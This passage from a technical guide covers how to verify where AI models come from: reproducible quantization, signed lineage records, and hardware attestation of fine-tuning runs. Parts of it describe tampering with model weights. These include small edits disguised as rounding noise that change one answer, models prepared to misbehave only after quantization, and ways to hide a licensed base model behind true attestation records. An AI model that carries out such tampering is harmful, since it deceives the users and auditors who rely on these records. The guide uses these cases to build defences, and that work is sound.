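| The software release and how somebody compiled it | One older release adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on. None of six builds reproduced the published file, and the best matched 170 of its 339 tensors. |

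The recipe can be recovered from the finished file, which records the precision of each tensor, but the calibration file can't. When Liu and Tsai replaced the published calibration file with their recomputed version, 141 of 335 tensors changed, so the uploader has to publish the exact file and include its digest in the signed statement.

The compiler matters because of rounding. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the processor rounds that to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it does both operations at once and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Both answers are legitimate, and which one a program gets depends on the processor and how the program was compiled.

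During quantization, llama.cpp tries many scaling factors for each small block of weights and keeps the one with the least error. When two factors are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and therefore the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four ways on an Apple M4 and on an x86 machine running Linux. Three of the four pairs of files differed. Repeating the job on the same machine always gave the same file.

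One compiler setting, which forbids the combined operation, made all four pairs match. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 10.744 to 10.750. A proposal to make this setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. It seems easy to accept, though it wouldn't help with existing files and may not be enough for every release of llama.cpp. With an earlier release, one of the four formats still gave slightly different bytes on the two kinds of processor for blocks that contain only zeros, even with the setting on.

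Even a perfect rebuild can have a different digest from the published file, because if the uploader used a calibration file, llama.cpp writes that file's path on the uploader's disk into the output's metadata. Liu and Tsai therefore compared the tensors one by one and ignored that part of the metadata. An uploader who wants others to check the work should give a digest of each tensor as well as of the whole file.

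### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who accepts an almost identical rebuild and attributes the remaining differences to rounding can miss tampering. On the model that Liu and Tsai studied most closely, rounding alone changed about 0.2% of the weights, nearly always by tiny amounts. They tried to distinguish tampering from rounding by the size of the changes. Crude tampering stood out once it affected enough weights, but a verifier who didn't know how the uploader's software was compiled had to tolerate up to about two million altered weights in a model of 1.5 billion.

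A careful attacker needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai edited only the numbers that represent a single word and kept every change small enough to pass for rounding. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack failed on a third prompt, but it still shows that a statistical check can't replace checking that the bytes are identical.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. A quantized model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the number a verifier must rebuild to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one is roughly

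3 × 27,000,000 / 100 = 810,000

That is only 3% of the file, but if just one block were altered, the verifier would have to rebuild 95% of it. In either case, they would usually have to download all the source weights to check them against the signed digest, so they may as well repeat the whole conversion.

Liu and Tsai propose that a few independent people repeat conversions and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that other users can look up the results instead of repeating the work. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false statement if the settings are on record. Without that record, a mismatch proves very little, because the uploader can say that the rebuilder used the wrong compiler.

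An exact match also doesn't rule out a model prepared to behave well at full precision and misbehave once it is quantized. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, cites a success rate of 88.7% for attacks of this type. The volunteer who quantizes such a model honestly signs a true statement, and everyone who rebuilds the file will reproduce the harmful version exactly. Investigators can at least use the lineage to find the person who prepared the original.

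Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantization. It can take days on expensive hardware, the data is often private, and GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the result. Some quantization methods also run on GPUs and may have the same problem. Hardware that certifies what ran is a possible alternative to repeating these steps.

### What the IETF draft would record

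Sharif's proposal includes a signed record designed for quantization. The proposal is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Anybody can submit such a draft, and no IETF group has adopted this one. Sharif posted a revision in August, before the March 2026 version expired in October.

The record contains the digest and signature of the source weights, the quantization method, the digest of the quantized file, and the name and digest of the conversion program. For each layer, it also gives the digests before and after quantization and two measures of how much the weights changed. Software should reject a model if the errors are too large, but the draft does not define a limit, so others must set one.

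The list of layers is the most useful part, because it lets a rebuilder compare weights even if a folder name in the metadata differs. The error limits are less useful. A verifier needs the source weights to check the reported errors, and with those weights could repeat the conversion instead. Liu and Tsai also point out that a small targeted edit would stay within the limits.

The draft also omits some of what someone would need to rebuild the quantized model. It gives the method as a preset name such as "gguf-q4_k_m", which was not enough to reproduce any of the 23 versions in Liu and Tsai's test. It has no entry for the calibration file. The digest identifies the conversion program exactly, but someone with a different type of computer can't run that program, and the digest doesn't show how to compile an equivalent. Adding a fuller description of the method, an entry for the calibration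 file and instructions for compiling the program would take a few lines and would let strangers test the quantizer's claims.

Sharif's digests don't fit OMS very well either, because the draft hashes the weight tensors in a standard order, while OMS hashes files. The advantage of a tensor digest is that it should stay the same if somebody repacks the same weights from four files into eight. But it leaves out the tokenizer and configuration, and a verifier can't match it to an OMS root digest without having the weights and computing both digests.

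### How much use passes through other people's copies

None of this would matter much if most people used the original releases, but a large share of them don't. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, counting only models created in that year. The study also followed the most popular models over time, weighted by downloads:

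| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar light fine-tunes | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Hugging Face (2026) says that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models shape much of what ordinary users can run. It counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included.

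Downloads are a rough measure of use. The study counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a company that downloads a file once and copies it to 500 machines counts as one. Automated software inflates the count by downloading models that nobody runs. The growth in quantized models is probably too large for either problem to explain.

Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to get derived models signed. The study's sample of the most popular models, 2,875 in all, accounted for 49.6% of downloads since 2020. (Hugging Face gives the same percentage for the top 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the study.) Liu and Tsai's 198 repositories came from only 61 publishers. Persuading a few dozen people and groups to sign would cover a good part of what users download, even if other uploaders never did.

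### Signature files that get lost

A signature in a separate file is easy to leave behind, because someone who downloads one of the twenty GGUF files in a repository has no particular reason to fetch `model.sig` as well.

People who quantize a model have good reason to drop the parent's signature, because it can't be used to verify the new file. If they leave the old `model.sig` in the folder, the check will fail and the model will look tampered with. They could store the parent's signature under another name, next to their own statement, but there is no standard name for it or standard place for software to look.

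ralphbean follows a model from its author to a public hub, then to a company's security team and the company's internal registry. At each stop somebody may add statements, and the security team may keep all, some or none of the earlier ones. A team that discards them can sign a summary saying that it checked them. Colleagues who trust the team lose little by this. An outside auditor loses more, since they can no longer check the originals, and a later discovery that the fine-tuner's key was stolen would be hard to trace to the models it affected.

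Many companies keep models in the same kind of registry as their software containers. ralphbean recommends storing each signed statement there as a separate item linked to the model, so that adding one doesn't change the model's digest in the registry. But a copying tool that doesn't follow the links will transfer the model without the statements. Whoever sets up the transfer should verify the copy at its destination and treat a missing statement as a failed transfer.

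### What peer-to-peer mirrors preserve

Exact copies have none of these difficulties, even if they come from a disreputable source. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a service that mirrors Hugging Face models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers. The service covers models under the permissive Apache-2.0 and MIT licences, and lists more than 669,000 that qualify. Each file comes with Hugging Face's SHA-256 digest for it.

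A matching digest shows only that the mirror has the same bytes that Hugging Face had. If an impostor uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the mirror's copy will still match. Anyone can reserve a name on Pirate Face, so a name there doesn't establish who owns it until the owner verifies the matching Hugging Face account.

A publisher's signature from the original repository works just as well on the mirror, as long as the torrent contains all the signed files.

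Mirrors could also help verify lineage. Base models disappear from Hugging Face every week, and a statement that identifies a deleted parent by digest is much easier to test if a copy survives somewhere. It is uncertain how long the copies will last. Pirate Face promises permanence, but its front page listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB download, apparently with only one person sharing it. The torrents can also fetch files from Hugging Face itself, but only while the original is still there.

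### Why volunteers may not sign

Signing takes one command and a login, but a volunteer gets very little in return, because Hugging Face doesn't appear to display OMS signatures and hardly anyone checks them. The volunteer would also have to publish the identity and login provider behind the signature somewhere an impostor can't edit.

Uploaders also have reasons not to sign. Signing through Sigstore permanently records the signer's email address in a public log, which won't appeal to someone who uploads under a pseudonym. They could use a separate email account or a bare key, but then a newcomer's signature gives others almost no reason to trust it. A licence holder can also quote a signed statement about a parent model in a complaint, and a careful volunteer who makes one mistake in a signed statement is easier to blame than someone who signs nothing.

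Signing makes more sense for an established uploader such as bartowski. His reputation gives people a reason to check that a file on another site is really his, and a signature would let them do so. He can keep using a pseudonym, because downloaders only need evidence that the same person made this file and the earlier ones they liked.

Changing the software that uploaders already use will probably achieve more than appealing to good practice. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 19 model cards listed the llama.cpp release used for the conversion, and 18 of those came from the standard templates of two publishers. A publisher who adds a line to a template automatically includes it with every model they release. If the common conversion scripts wrote the parent's digest, the recipe and the compiler settings into each file, much of the record would exist before anyone decided whether to sign it.

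Publishers can also convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated pipeline that converts the company's Granite models to GGUF, quantizes them, tests them and uploads the results. IBM could sign those files with the identity it uses for the originals, so downloaders would have to trust one signer instead of two. This won't replace the volunteers, because IBM converts only the models that meet its criteria. Users also evidently want more choice than publishers offer, since bartowski has quantized a Granite model too.

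## Record a training run with hardware attestation

The medical software company can sign a statement that it made `example-8b-clinic` from the checkpoint with digest c41e70, but its customers can't realistically check this by repeating the fine-tuning. The company can run the fine-tuning on a computer whose chips record what ran and sign the record with a key that the company can't access. Customers then have to trust the chips' makers and the software named in the record, but they no longer have to rely on the company's own statement about the base model.

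A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. It needs no special chip, but it is far too slow for verifying a language model's training run. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes for one training step of a small image classifier, and training a language model takes thousands of steps.

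### Two kinds of hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, present in most servers, that records what the computer loads. When the computer starts, its firmware hashes the boot loader before running it, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and so on. Each of these digests is a measurement. The TPM keeps them in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), and software can change a register only by extending it:

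new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

If the company boots the computer with an altered operating system, the boot loader sends that system's digest to the TPM before the system gets control. Nothing the system later adds to the register can restore the value a verifier expects.

The TPM reports its register values to a verifier in a quote, which is a signed copy of those values. It signs with an attestation key that never leaves the chip, and a certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The verifier can supply a random number, called a challenge, for the quote to include, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new. Microsoft also describes an event log, a list of the individual measurements from which a verifier can recompute the register values.

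A TPM does not protect the software after recording it. If an administrator alters the training program in memory an hour into the job, the registers and the quote stay the same.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) also isolates the program while it runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks all other software on the machine from accessing it, even the software that manages its virtual machines. Intel's SGX protects a single program in an area called an enclave, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so ordinary training software can run inside with few changes. NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that brings the GPU into the protected area and encrypts its connection to the processor.

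A trusted execution environment (TEE) measures software at launch and signs quotes, which report those measurements. Intel's quotes include a 64-byte field for data that the protected program supplies. The field can hold the digest of a longer record, so a quote can cover a base model or a dataset.

### The procedure, step by step

For the clinical fine-tune, the company would do the following on a machine with a TEE:

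1. Start the machine from a published software image that contains the operating system, the training program and a small script for hashing files. The processor measures the image, and the GPU reports its own firmware and settings.
2. Read the base checkpoint into protected memory, hash it there, and train from that copy.
3. Hash the clinical notes and the training settings as the program reads them.
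4. Run the fine-tuning.
5. Hash the new checkpoint before it leaves protected memory.
6. Put all the digests into one record, hash the record, and have the chip sign a quote that contains the result.

The script in step 2 has to hash the copy that the program uses. If it hashed the file on disk and the program then read the file again, the company could swap in another model between the two reads.

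On a machine with only a TPM, the software extends the digests into spare registers, and the quote covers those.

### What the record says about one fine-tune

The finished record might look like this, with invented digests:

| Entry | Value | Who or what certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its security firmware | Genuine Intel TDX, current version | The processor, directly |
| Software image at launch | 4ab9d0... | The processor, directly |
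| GPU | Genuine H100, confidential mode on | The GPU, directly |
| Digest of the entries below | 90e3c7... | The processor, but only as data that the measured software supplied |
| Customer's challenge | 5517 | The measured software |
| Base checkpoint | c41e70... | The measured software |
| Training data | a8d2f6... | The measured software |
| Training settings | 1be094... | The measured software |
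| Operation | fine-tuning | The measured software |
| New checkpoint | 7d2b19... | The measured software |

The processor does not check which base model the software loaded. A two-line program could supply the digest c41e70 without loading any weights, and the processor would sign that too. The customer would notice only because the software measurement would differ from 4ab9d0. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes an SGX or TDX quote as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash". The customer therefore needs to know what the software with that hash does, either from its published source code or from an auditor who has read it.

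The customer then checks the quote's signature against Intel's root certificate and the GPU's report against NVIDIA's. Next, they hash the lower entries to confirm that they produce 90e3c7. Finally, they compare c41e70 with the laboratory's signed release and 7d2b19 with their own copy of the model. The comparison with the laboratory's release works only if the script uses the same hash settings as the laboratory's OMS signature.

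### Fine-tuning on a rented machine with a TPM

AICert is an open-source tool from Mithril Security, a startup, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning.

The user writes a settings file that names a base model and a dataset. AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft Azure, starts it from a fixed image, downloads the inputs and runs Axolotl, a common fine-tuning program. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert records the digests of the inputs in register 14 and those of the outputs in register 8. The user gets back the model and a file containing the quote.

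The example in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on a small set of instructions. By default it runs on an Azure machine with an NVIDIA A100. The fine-tuning program can't connect to outside networks, so it can't fetch a different model after AICert has hashed the declared one. The firewall rules are part of the measured image, so changing them would change the quote.

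The settings file identifies TinyLlama by a 40-character value from SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have created different files with the same digest. The tool also can't check whether the inputs are the right ones. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says that users have to compare the input and output digests with known values by hand. It adds that the figure for computing power comes from the training software, so the TPM certifies it no more directly than it certifies the base model.

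AICert guards against a dishonest model builder but requires complete trust in the cloud provider. This is because it relies on a virtual TPM that Azure provides, and Microsoft says that Azure issues the certificate for the TPM's attestation key. A dishonest cloud operator could presumably forge a quote or alter the job while it runs. Users also have to trust the image and the checking tool, or inspect the code themselves.

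Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* promises "no slowdown" during training but gives no timings. This is plausible, since the TPM is idle while the model trains and hashing a few gigabytes takes seconds. Aguirre and Millet say that nobody outside the project had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. AICert can't record training from scratch. The project's listing shows no code changes after June 2024, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still warned against using AICert in production in August 2025.

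### Training a classifier inside an enclave

Using a TEE removes the need to trust the machine's operator. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers inside SGX enclaves, which signed claims that model cards normally state without proof. They assume the model's maker controls everything on the machine outside the enclave, including the operating system. The verifier still has to trust Intel and any organisation that vouches for something a computer can't measure, such as where a dataset came from.

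For training, Laminator binds the digests of the dataset, the network description, the training settings and the finished model. Other enclaves certify a model's accuracy on a test set, the make-up of a dataset, or which model produced a particular answer. The verifier keeps a list of the claims allowed for each enclave measurement, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy can't issue a proof of training.

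There is no entry for a base model because all the test models were trained from scratch. Adding one should be simple, since Laminator can certify anything a Python script can measure and the script would only need to hash one more file.

The researchers trained six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights on an Intel Xeon processor. In the worst case, hashing and signing added 35 milliseconds to an 11-second job, or 0.32%. For the largest model, hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds to a job of nearly 11 hours.

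Those percentages compare running in an enclave with and without producing a proof, so they exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, which may be large. A model with only 2 million weights took 59 hours to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews, presumably because of both the enclave and the lack of a GPU. Duddu and colleagues left GPUs, and therefore language models of useful size, to later work.

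### Linking one job to the next

A model with several ancestors needs a record for each job and a way to link the records. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that does this. Before a job uses a model or dataset, Atlas checks the record of how it was made, then includes that record's digest in the job's own record. A verifier can follow these digests backwards, as with the signed statements for `example-8b-clinic`, but here each record also contains evidence from the hardware.

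The records are C2PA manifests. Each contains the Intel TDX measurements and the digests of the inputs and outputs, and is signed with a key that the TEE generated. A modified version of Rekor, the Sigstore log, stores the manifests and rejects any with an invalid signature or measurement.

Atlas is meant to expose dishonest model makers, training services and hubs, even if they work together. Its design assumes that the log operator and the people who check the records can be trusted, and that the hardware has no known flaws. It does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

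The researchers tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, and bge-reranker, which sorts search results by relevance and has some versions built on 2-billion-weight models. The reranker job ran on Intel Xeon processors. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, and writing manifests accounted for most of the added time. Caching cut the time needed to check records by up to half.

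The paper calls these tests preliminary and gives no run times or dataset sizes, so the 8% is hard to apply to other jobs. The prototype had no signed report from a GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues also point out that Atlas hashes whole files, but a training program that fetches records from disk during training may read data that differs from what Atlas hashed.

### Fine-tuning a language model on a GPU

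In January 2026 several of Laminator's developers published PAL\*M, which applies the method to language models. It runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, and each record includes the GPU's signed report. If the company used an ordinary GPU outside the protected area, that report would be missing and the check would fail.

For fine-tuning, PAL\*M binds the digests of the base model, its tokenizer, the training settings, the type of operation, the data and the finished model. A customer can use this record to identify the model the company started from. The same format covers quantization, including methods that outsiders can't repeat exactly. It allows only one base model, so it would have to be extended to cover merges.

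Large datasets were the hardest part. They often don't fit in protected memory, so training programs leave them on disk and fetch records in random order. The company controls the disk and could change a record at any time. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it arrives, but an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Instead, it turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 101 and three records whose numbers are 5, 7 and 11:

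5 × 7 × 11 = 385, which leaves a remainder of 82

Multiplying the numbers in a different order gives the same result. If somebody alters the middle record so that its number becomes 8, the product is 440 and the remainder is 36. The real prime has 2,048 bits. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records on the disk changes the result.

A customer who knows only the dataset's SHA-256 digest can't compare it with this remainder. PAL\*M can produce a separate signed record showing that the digest and the remainder came from the same data. This took 5.6 minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so at that rate the whole collection would take more than nine hours. Each dataset needs only one such record.

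Chantasantitam and colleagues ran every test on a single H100. The table shows how much extra time the records took:

| Job | Length | Extra time, data in memory | Extra time, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch | 6.7 hours | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | about 4.4 hours | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 5.4 to 6 hours | 0.1% | 2.1% |
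| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion weights) | 2.8 hours | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 13 minutes | 4.8% (no dataset) | – |

For Phi-4-Mini with data on disk, the run times in the paper imply an overhead of 1.4%. Most of the overhead comes from hashing. In the Llama run, the program fetched about 51,800 records from disk and spent 2.36 milliseconds hashing each, for a total of roughly two minutes. Signing took about a second, regardless of the size of the job.

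As with Laminator, these figures exclude the overhead of the protected hardware, because the baseline was the same machine in the same mode without PAL\*M. All three fine-tunes used LoRA, which trains an adapter rather than the whole model, so the largest model that PAL\*M has recorded training in full is GPT-2, from 2019.

The threat model allows an attacker to control the host machine, its disk and the network. It excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU, and leaves side channels to other defences. Using the Tamarin Prover, a tool for checking security protocols, the researchers proved that an attacker within those limits can't forge or reuse a record. The proof treats the processor and GPU as one unit, so it doesn't cover an attacker replacing the GPU partway through. Asokan also lists attacks on the running software as an open problem. If an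 attacker uses a bug in the training program to take control of it, its launch measurement will still look right.

### How far this is from a frontier model

The longest training run that PAL\*M has recorded took about seven hours on one H100 GPU. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, more than four million times as much computing time, to train Llama 3.1 405B. That open-weight model, released in 2024, has over 3,000 times as many weights as GPT-2. Training the best models of 2026 is unlikely to take less computing time than Llama 3.1 405B did.

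The gap hardly matters for many derived models. Adapters and quantized versions of an 8-billion-weight model are common on model hubs, and one GPU is enough to make them. A company that rents a protected H100 could record such a job today with a few minutes of extra time, but it would be relying on a research prototype.

The gap matters much more for base models. A customer who must avoid a particular model would like proof that the base model's developer started from random weights. Only a record of the entire original run could prove this, and nobody has demonstrated such a record for a model anywhere near the frontier.

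The hardware itself has moved further than these recording systems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two larger models on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with and without protection. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they took the security of the hardware as given. They measured these times:

| Model and number format | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
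|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts, 16-bit | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts is a network that uses only part of its weights for each piece of text. The GPUs calculated just as fast with protection on, and all the lost time went to encrypting the data they sent one another. A developer might well accept a 13% slowdown for a fine-tune but hesitate to accept it for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, and their test did not record inputs and outputs, so a recording system would still have to add such a record.

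### Runs that use many machines

A frontier run needs thousands of GPUs, and a machine usually holds eight. Normally the network card reads data straight from GPU memory and sends it to the next machine. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor on both machines. Asad and Grunseid did not time these transfers, but their other figures allow a rough estimate.

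After each training step, the machines must combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For 41 billion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 82 GB, or about 10 GB for each of eight GPUs. The encrypted connection between a GPU and its processor carries about 10 GB per second, so sending the gradients out takes about a second, and so does bringing the combined ones back. If the GPUs had to wait, that would add about 13% to a 15.8-second step. Developers can avoid some of this delay by sending data while the GPUs calculate. But methods that split each layer of the network across machines send data far more often, so they would slow down much more.

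A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), should let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but it was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

| Part of a large run | What hardware could cover in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programs and data in one machine's memory | Covered by Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent |
| Calculations on the GPU | Covered on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 |
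| Data passing between GPUs in one machine | Covered on the B200, at the cost shown above |
| Data on disk | Covered if the measured software hashes everything it reads |
| Data passing between machines | Possible by the slower route through the processors; cost not yet measured |
| One record for the whole run | Not yet demonstrated |

The last row is mostly a software problem. A run on 16,000 GPUs would involve 2,000 machines, each with its own quote and eight GPU reports. Each machine would have to check another machine's quote before accepting gradients from it. Otherwise an unprotected computer could join the run and send gradients that change the weights in whatever way its owner wanted, while the other 1,999 machines produced valid records. Machines also break down during a run that lasts months. Each replacement's quote has to be checked before it joins, and each restart from a saved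 checkpoint has to begin by hashing that checkpoint.

Data records from several machines are easy to combine. If each machine handles a share of the dataset, the verifier can multiply their remainders to get the remainder for the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest this but leave distributed training, including the problem of corrupted machines, to future work. Atlas also leaves distributed training to future work.

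Many large runs also use chips from other makers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes TEE support on these chips as inconsistent and concludes that training a large model entirely inside TEEs is impractical for now.

### Checking samples instead of protecting the whole run

AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a TEE only to check the run afterwards. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. During training, the cloud provider saves the state at the edges of each block and sends the customer digests of it. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and a TEE on an ordinary processor recomputes them and compares the results. The customer never sees the weights, so this also works for closed models. The base model's publisher must have released a digest, because the first block's starting state has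 to match it.

This catches a provider who cuts corners throughout the run, but it is weaker against one who lies about the base model. Suppose that a run has 8,000 blocks, with eight blocks side by side covering all the layers at any one time. The provider begins with the correct base model, swaps in the weights of another during one group of steps, and trains honestly from there. Only eight blocks are false. If the customer checks 300 blocks, the chance of missing all eight is

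(1 − 300/8,000)⁸ = 0.74

so the provider would get away with it about three times out of four. The customer can improve the odds by checking more blocks, at a higher cost. The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences, and Liu and Tsai's work on quantized files showed how much a careful attacker can hide in such an allowance.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) divides the work differently. Its method was designed for differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The TEE keeps the weights and updates them itself. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, and the TEE checks a random sample by recomputing them. This looks better for proving lineage, because the GPU can't replace the weights outright and can influence them only through the gradients at each step. However, the TEE has to hold the whole model and apply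 every update, which would be a serious bottleneck for a very large model.

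## Judge what a hardware attestation proves

Suppose a hospital is considering `example-8b-clinic` and has both the checkpoint and the hardware record of its fine-tuning. A value such as 4ab9d0 is useless to the hospital until it has something to compare it with, and it has to trust whoever supplies each reference value:

| What the hospital checks | What it needs for comparison | Who supplies that |
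|---|---|---|
| The processor's signature | The chip maker's root key and list of revoked certificates | Intel or AMD |
| The GPU's report | Expected firmware and settings | NVIDIA |
| The firmware version | The oldest version without serious known flaws | The chip maker's security notices |
| The software image (4ab9d0) | The measurement of a program that somebody has read | The program's publisher, or an auditor |
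| The base checkpoint (c41e70) | A signed manifest | The laboratory |
| The training data (a8d2f6) | The digest of a known dataset | Often nobody, because the data is private |
| The new checkpoint (7d2b19) | The digest of the file in hand | The hospital itself |
| The processor's unique identifier | A list of machines in a guarded data centre | The cloud host |

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes these checks for AMD's equivalent of Intel TDX. A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the quote. The hospital's software should come with its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a key that the software downloads each time. It should also reject firmware with known flaws and any machine in debug mode, which lets the host read protected memory.

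Some verifiers rely on a chip maker to check part of the evidence. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how customers of Cohere, which sells access to language models, can check the protected machines that run the models. For AMD machines, software on the customer's side checks the processor's evidence, and an NVIDIA service checks the GPU's. For Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed result, so the customer relies on Intel both to make the chip and to check its evidence. Intel can prove that the service runs unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel's own SGX enclaves.

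### The software measurement

To find out what the measurement 4ab9d0 stands for, somebody has to build the image from its source code and get the same value. A timestamp or a different compiler can change the result, as with quantized files. Cohere publishes its source code and signs its list of expected measurements, so outsiders can repeat the build. A company that fine-tunes models could do the same.

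Whoever reads the code also has to know when the chip takes the measurement. On AMD's chips, the measurement covers what the machine loads at launch, including the firmware and the operating system's kernel, but not programs it reads from disk later. If the image runs whatever training program is on the disk, the company can replace that program without changing the measurement. The image therefore has to contain the training program or check its digest before running it. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel TDX has extra registers for software that loads after launch, which AMD's version lacks.

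### Freshness, and the file in hand

Cohere's AMD machines answer a new challenge each time a customer's software fetches their encryption key. That works for a running service, but a fine-tuning job that finished in March can't answer a challenge in December. In PAL\*M, which records language-model training, whoever orders the job supplies the challenge, a random number that goes into the record. If the hospital commissioned the fine-tune, the record would contain the hospital's own number, but later customers would see only a number that the company could have chosen itself.

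Even without a known date, nobody can attach an old record to a different checkpoint undetected, because the output digest wouldn't match. The date still helps in judging whether the hardware was secure. If an attack on the chip became public in May, anyone could then use it to forge a record of a run in March. A transparency log entry from March would rule out a forgery made after the attack became public, though the company might have known about the attack earlier.

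The output digest also has to match the digest of the downloaded file. If the hospital downloaded the volunteer's 4-bit version, the file's digest would be e093fa instead of 7d2b19. The fine-tuning record would then apply only to that file's parent, and the hospital would need separate evidence for the quantization.

### A true record that hides the base model

All these checks can succeed while the record conceals the model that the hospital cares about. Suppose that model X has a licence that forbids commercial use. An uploader downloads an unsigned copy, adds a tiny amount to one of its billions of weights and saves it. The model behaves as before, but its digest changes from 3b90f1 to f27c58. The uploader then rents a protected machine, fine-tunes the altered copy and publishes the result with this record:

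| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | f27c58 |
| Operation | fine-tuning |
| New checkpoint | 06dd4e |

Every line is true. The chips are genuine, the software is the approved version, and the new checkpoint did come from f27c58. But when the hospital looks up f27c58, it isn't on any publisher's signed list. f27c58 could be the uploader's own private model or X, and the hospital can't tell which, because similar files don't have similar digests. A signature from X's publisher would not help either, since it covers 3b90f1.

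Each record links a run's output to its inputs. If an input has its own record, the verifier can go back another step, and so on to the earliest record. The hardware provides no evidence of where the input to that earliest run came from. The run began either from random weights or from a checkpoint. If it began from a checkpoint, that checkpoint could be anything, including X with one weight changed, unless a party the verifier trusts has identified it.

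So every branch of the chain has to end with either a digest that a known publisher has signed or an attested run that started from random weights. If a branch ends any other way, part of the model's origin is unknown, however many valid quotes the chain contains.

The word "known" matters in this rule because the uploader could sign f27c58 with their own key and produce a valid signature. The verifier therefore needs a list of publishers whose signatures it accepts as endings.

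If training starts from random weights, the measured program has to generate them itself, because a file of supposedly random weights from the uploader could contain X. If a run resumes from a checkpoint, the digest of that checkpoint has to match the digest of the output from the earlier part of the run.

The rule will exclude some honest people, because many publishers don't sign their releases. A volunteer who fine-tunes an unsigned model under attestation has no signed digest to end the chain with. A verifier could instead accept a digest that it computed itself from the copy on the publisher's official account soon after release. That is weaker evidence than a signature, but it would still show that the altered copy of X isn't an official release.

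Even without a proper ending, the record has some use because it commits the uploader to one exact input file. A suspicious buyer can ask for the file with digest f27c58 and compare its weights with those of X. If the uploader claims to have lost the file, the buyer has a good reason not to buy.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A model's maker can prove that it was made from Y by showing one unbroken path back to Y, but has to account for every path to prove that it was not made from X.

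Suppose somebody makes a model through three rounds of merging, with two parents each time. It has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and Y is one of the eight. Three merge records and Y's signature are enough to show that Y is an ancestor. Showing that X is absent takes all seven merge records and a satisfactory ending for all eight original models, which makes fifteen documents instead of four. If each document has a 90% chance of being available, independently of the others, the chances of having a complete set are:

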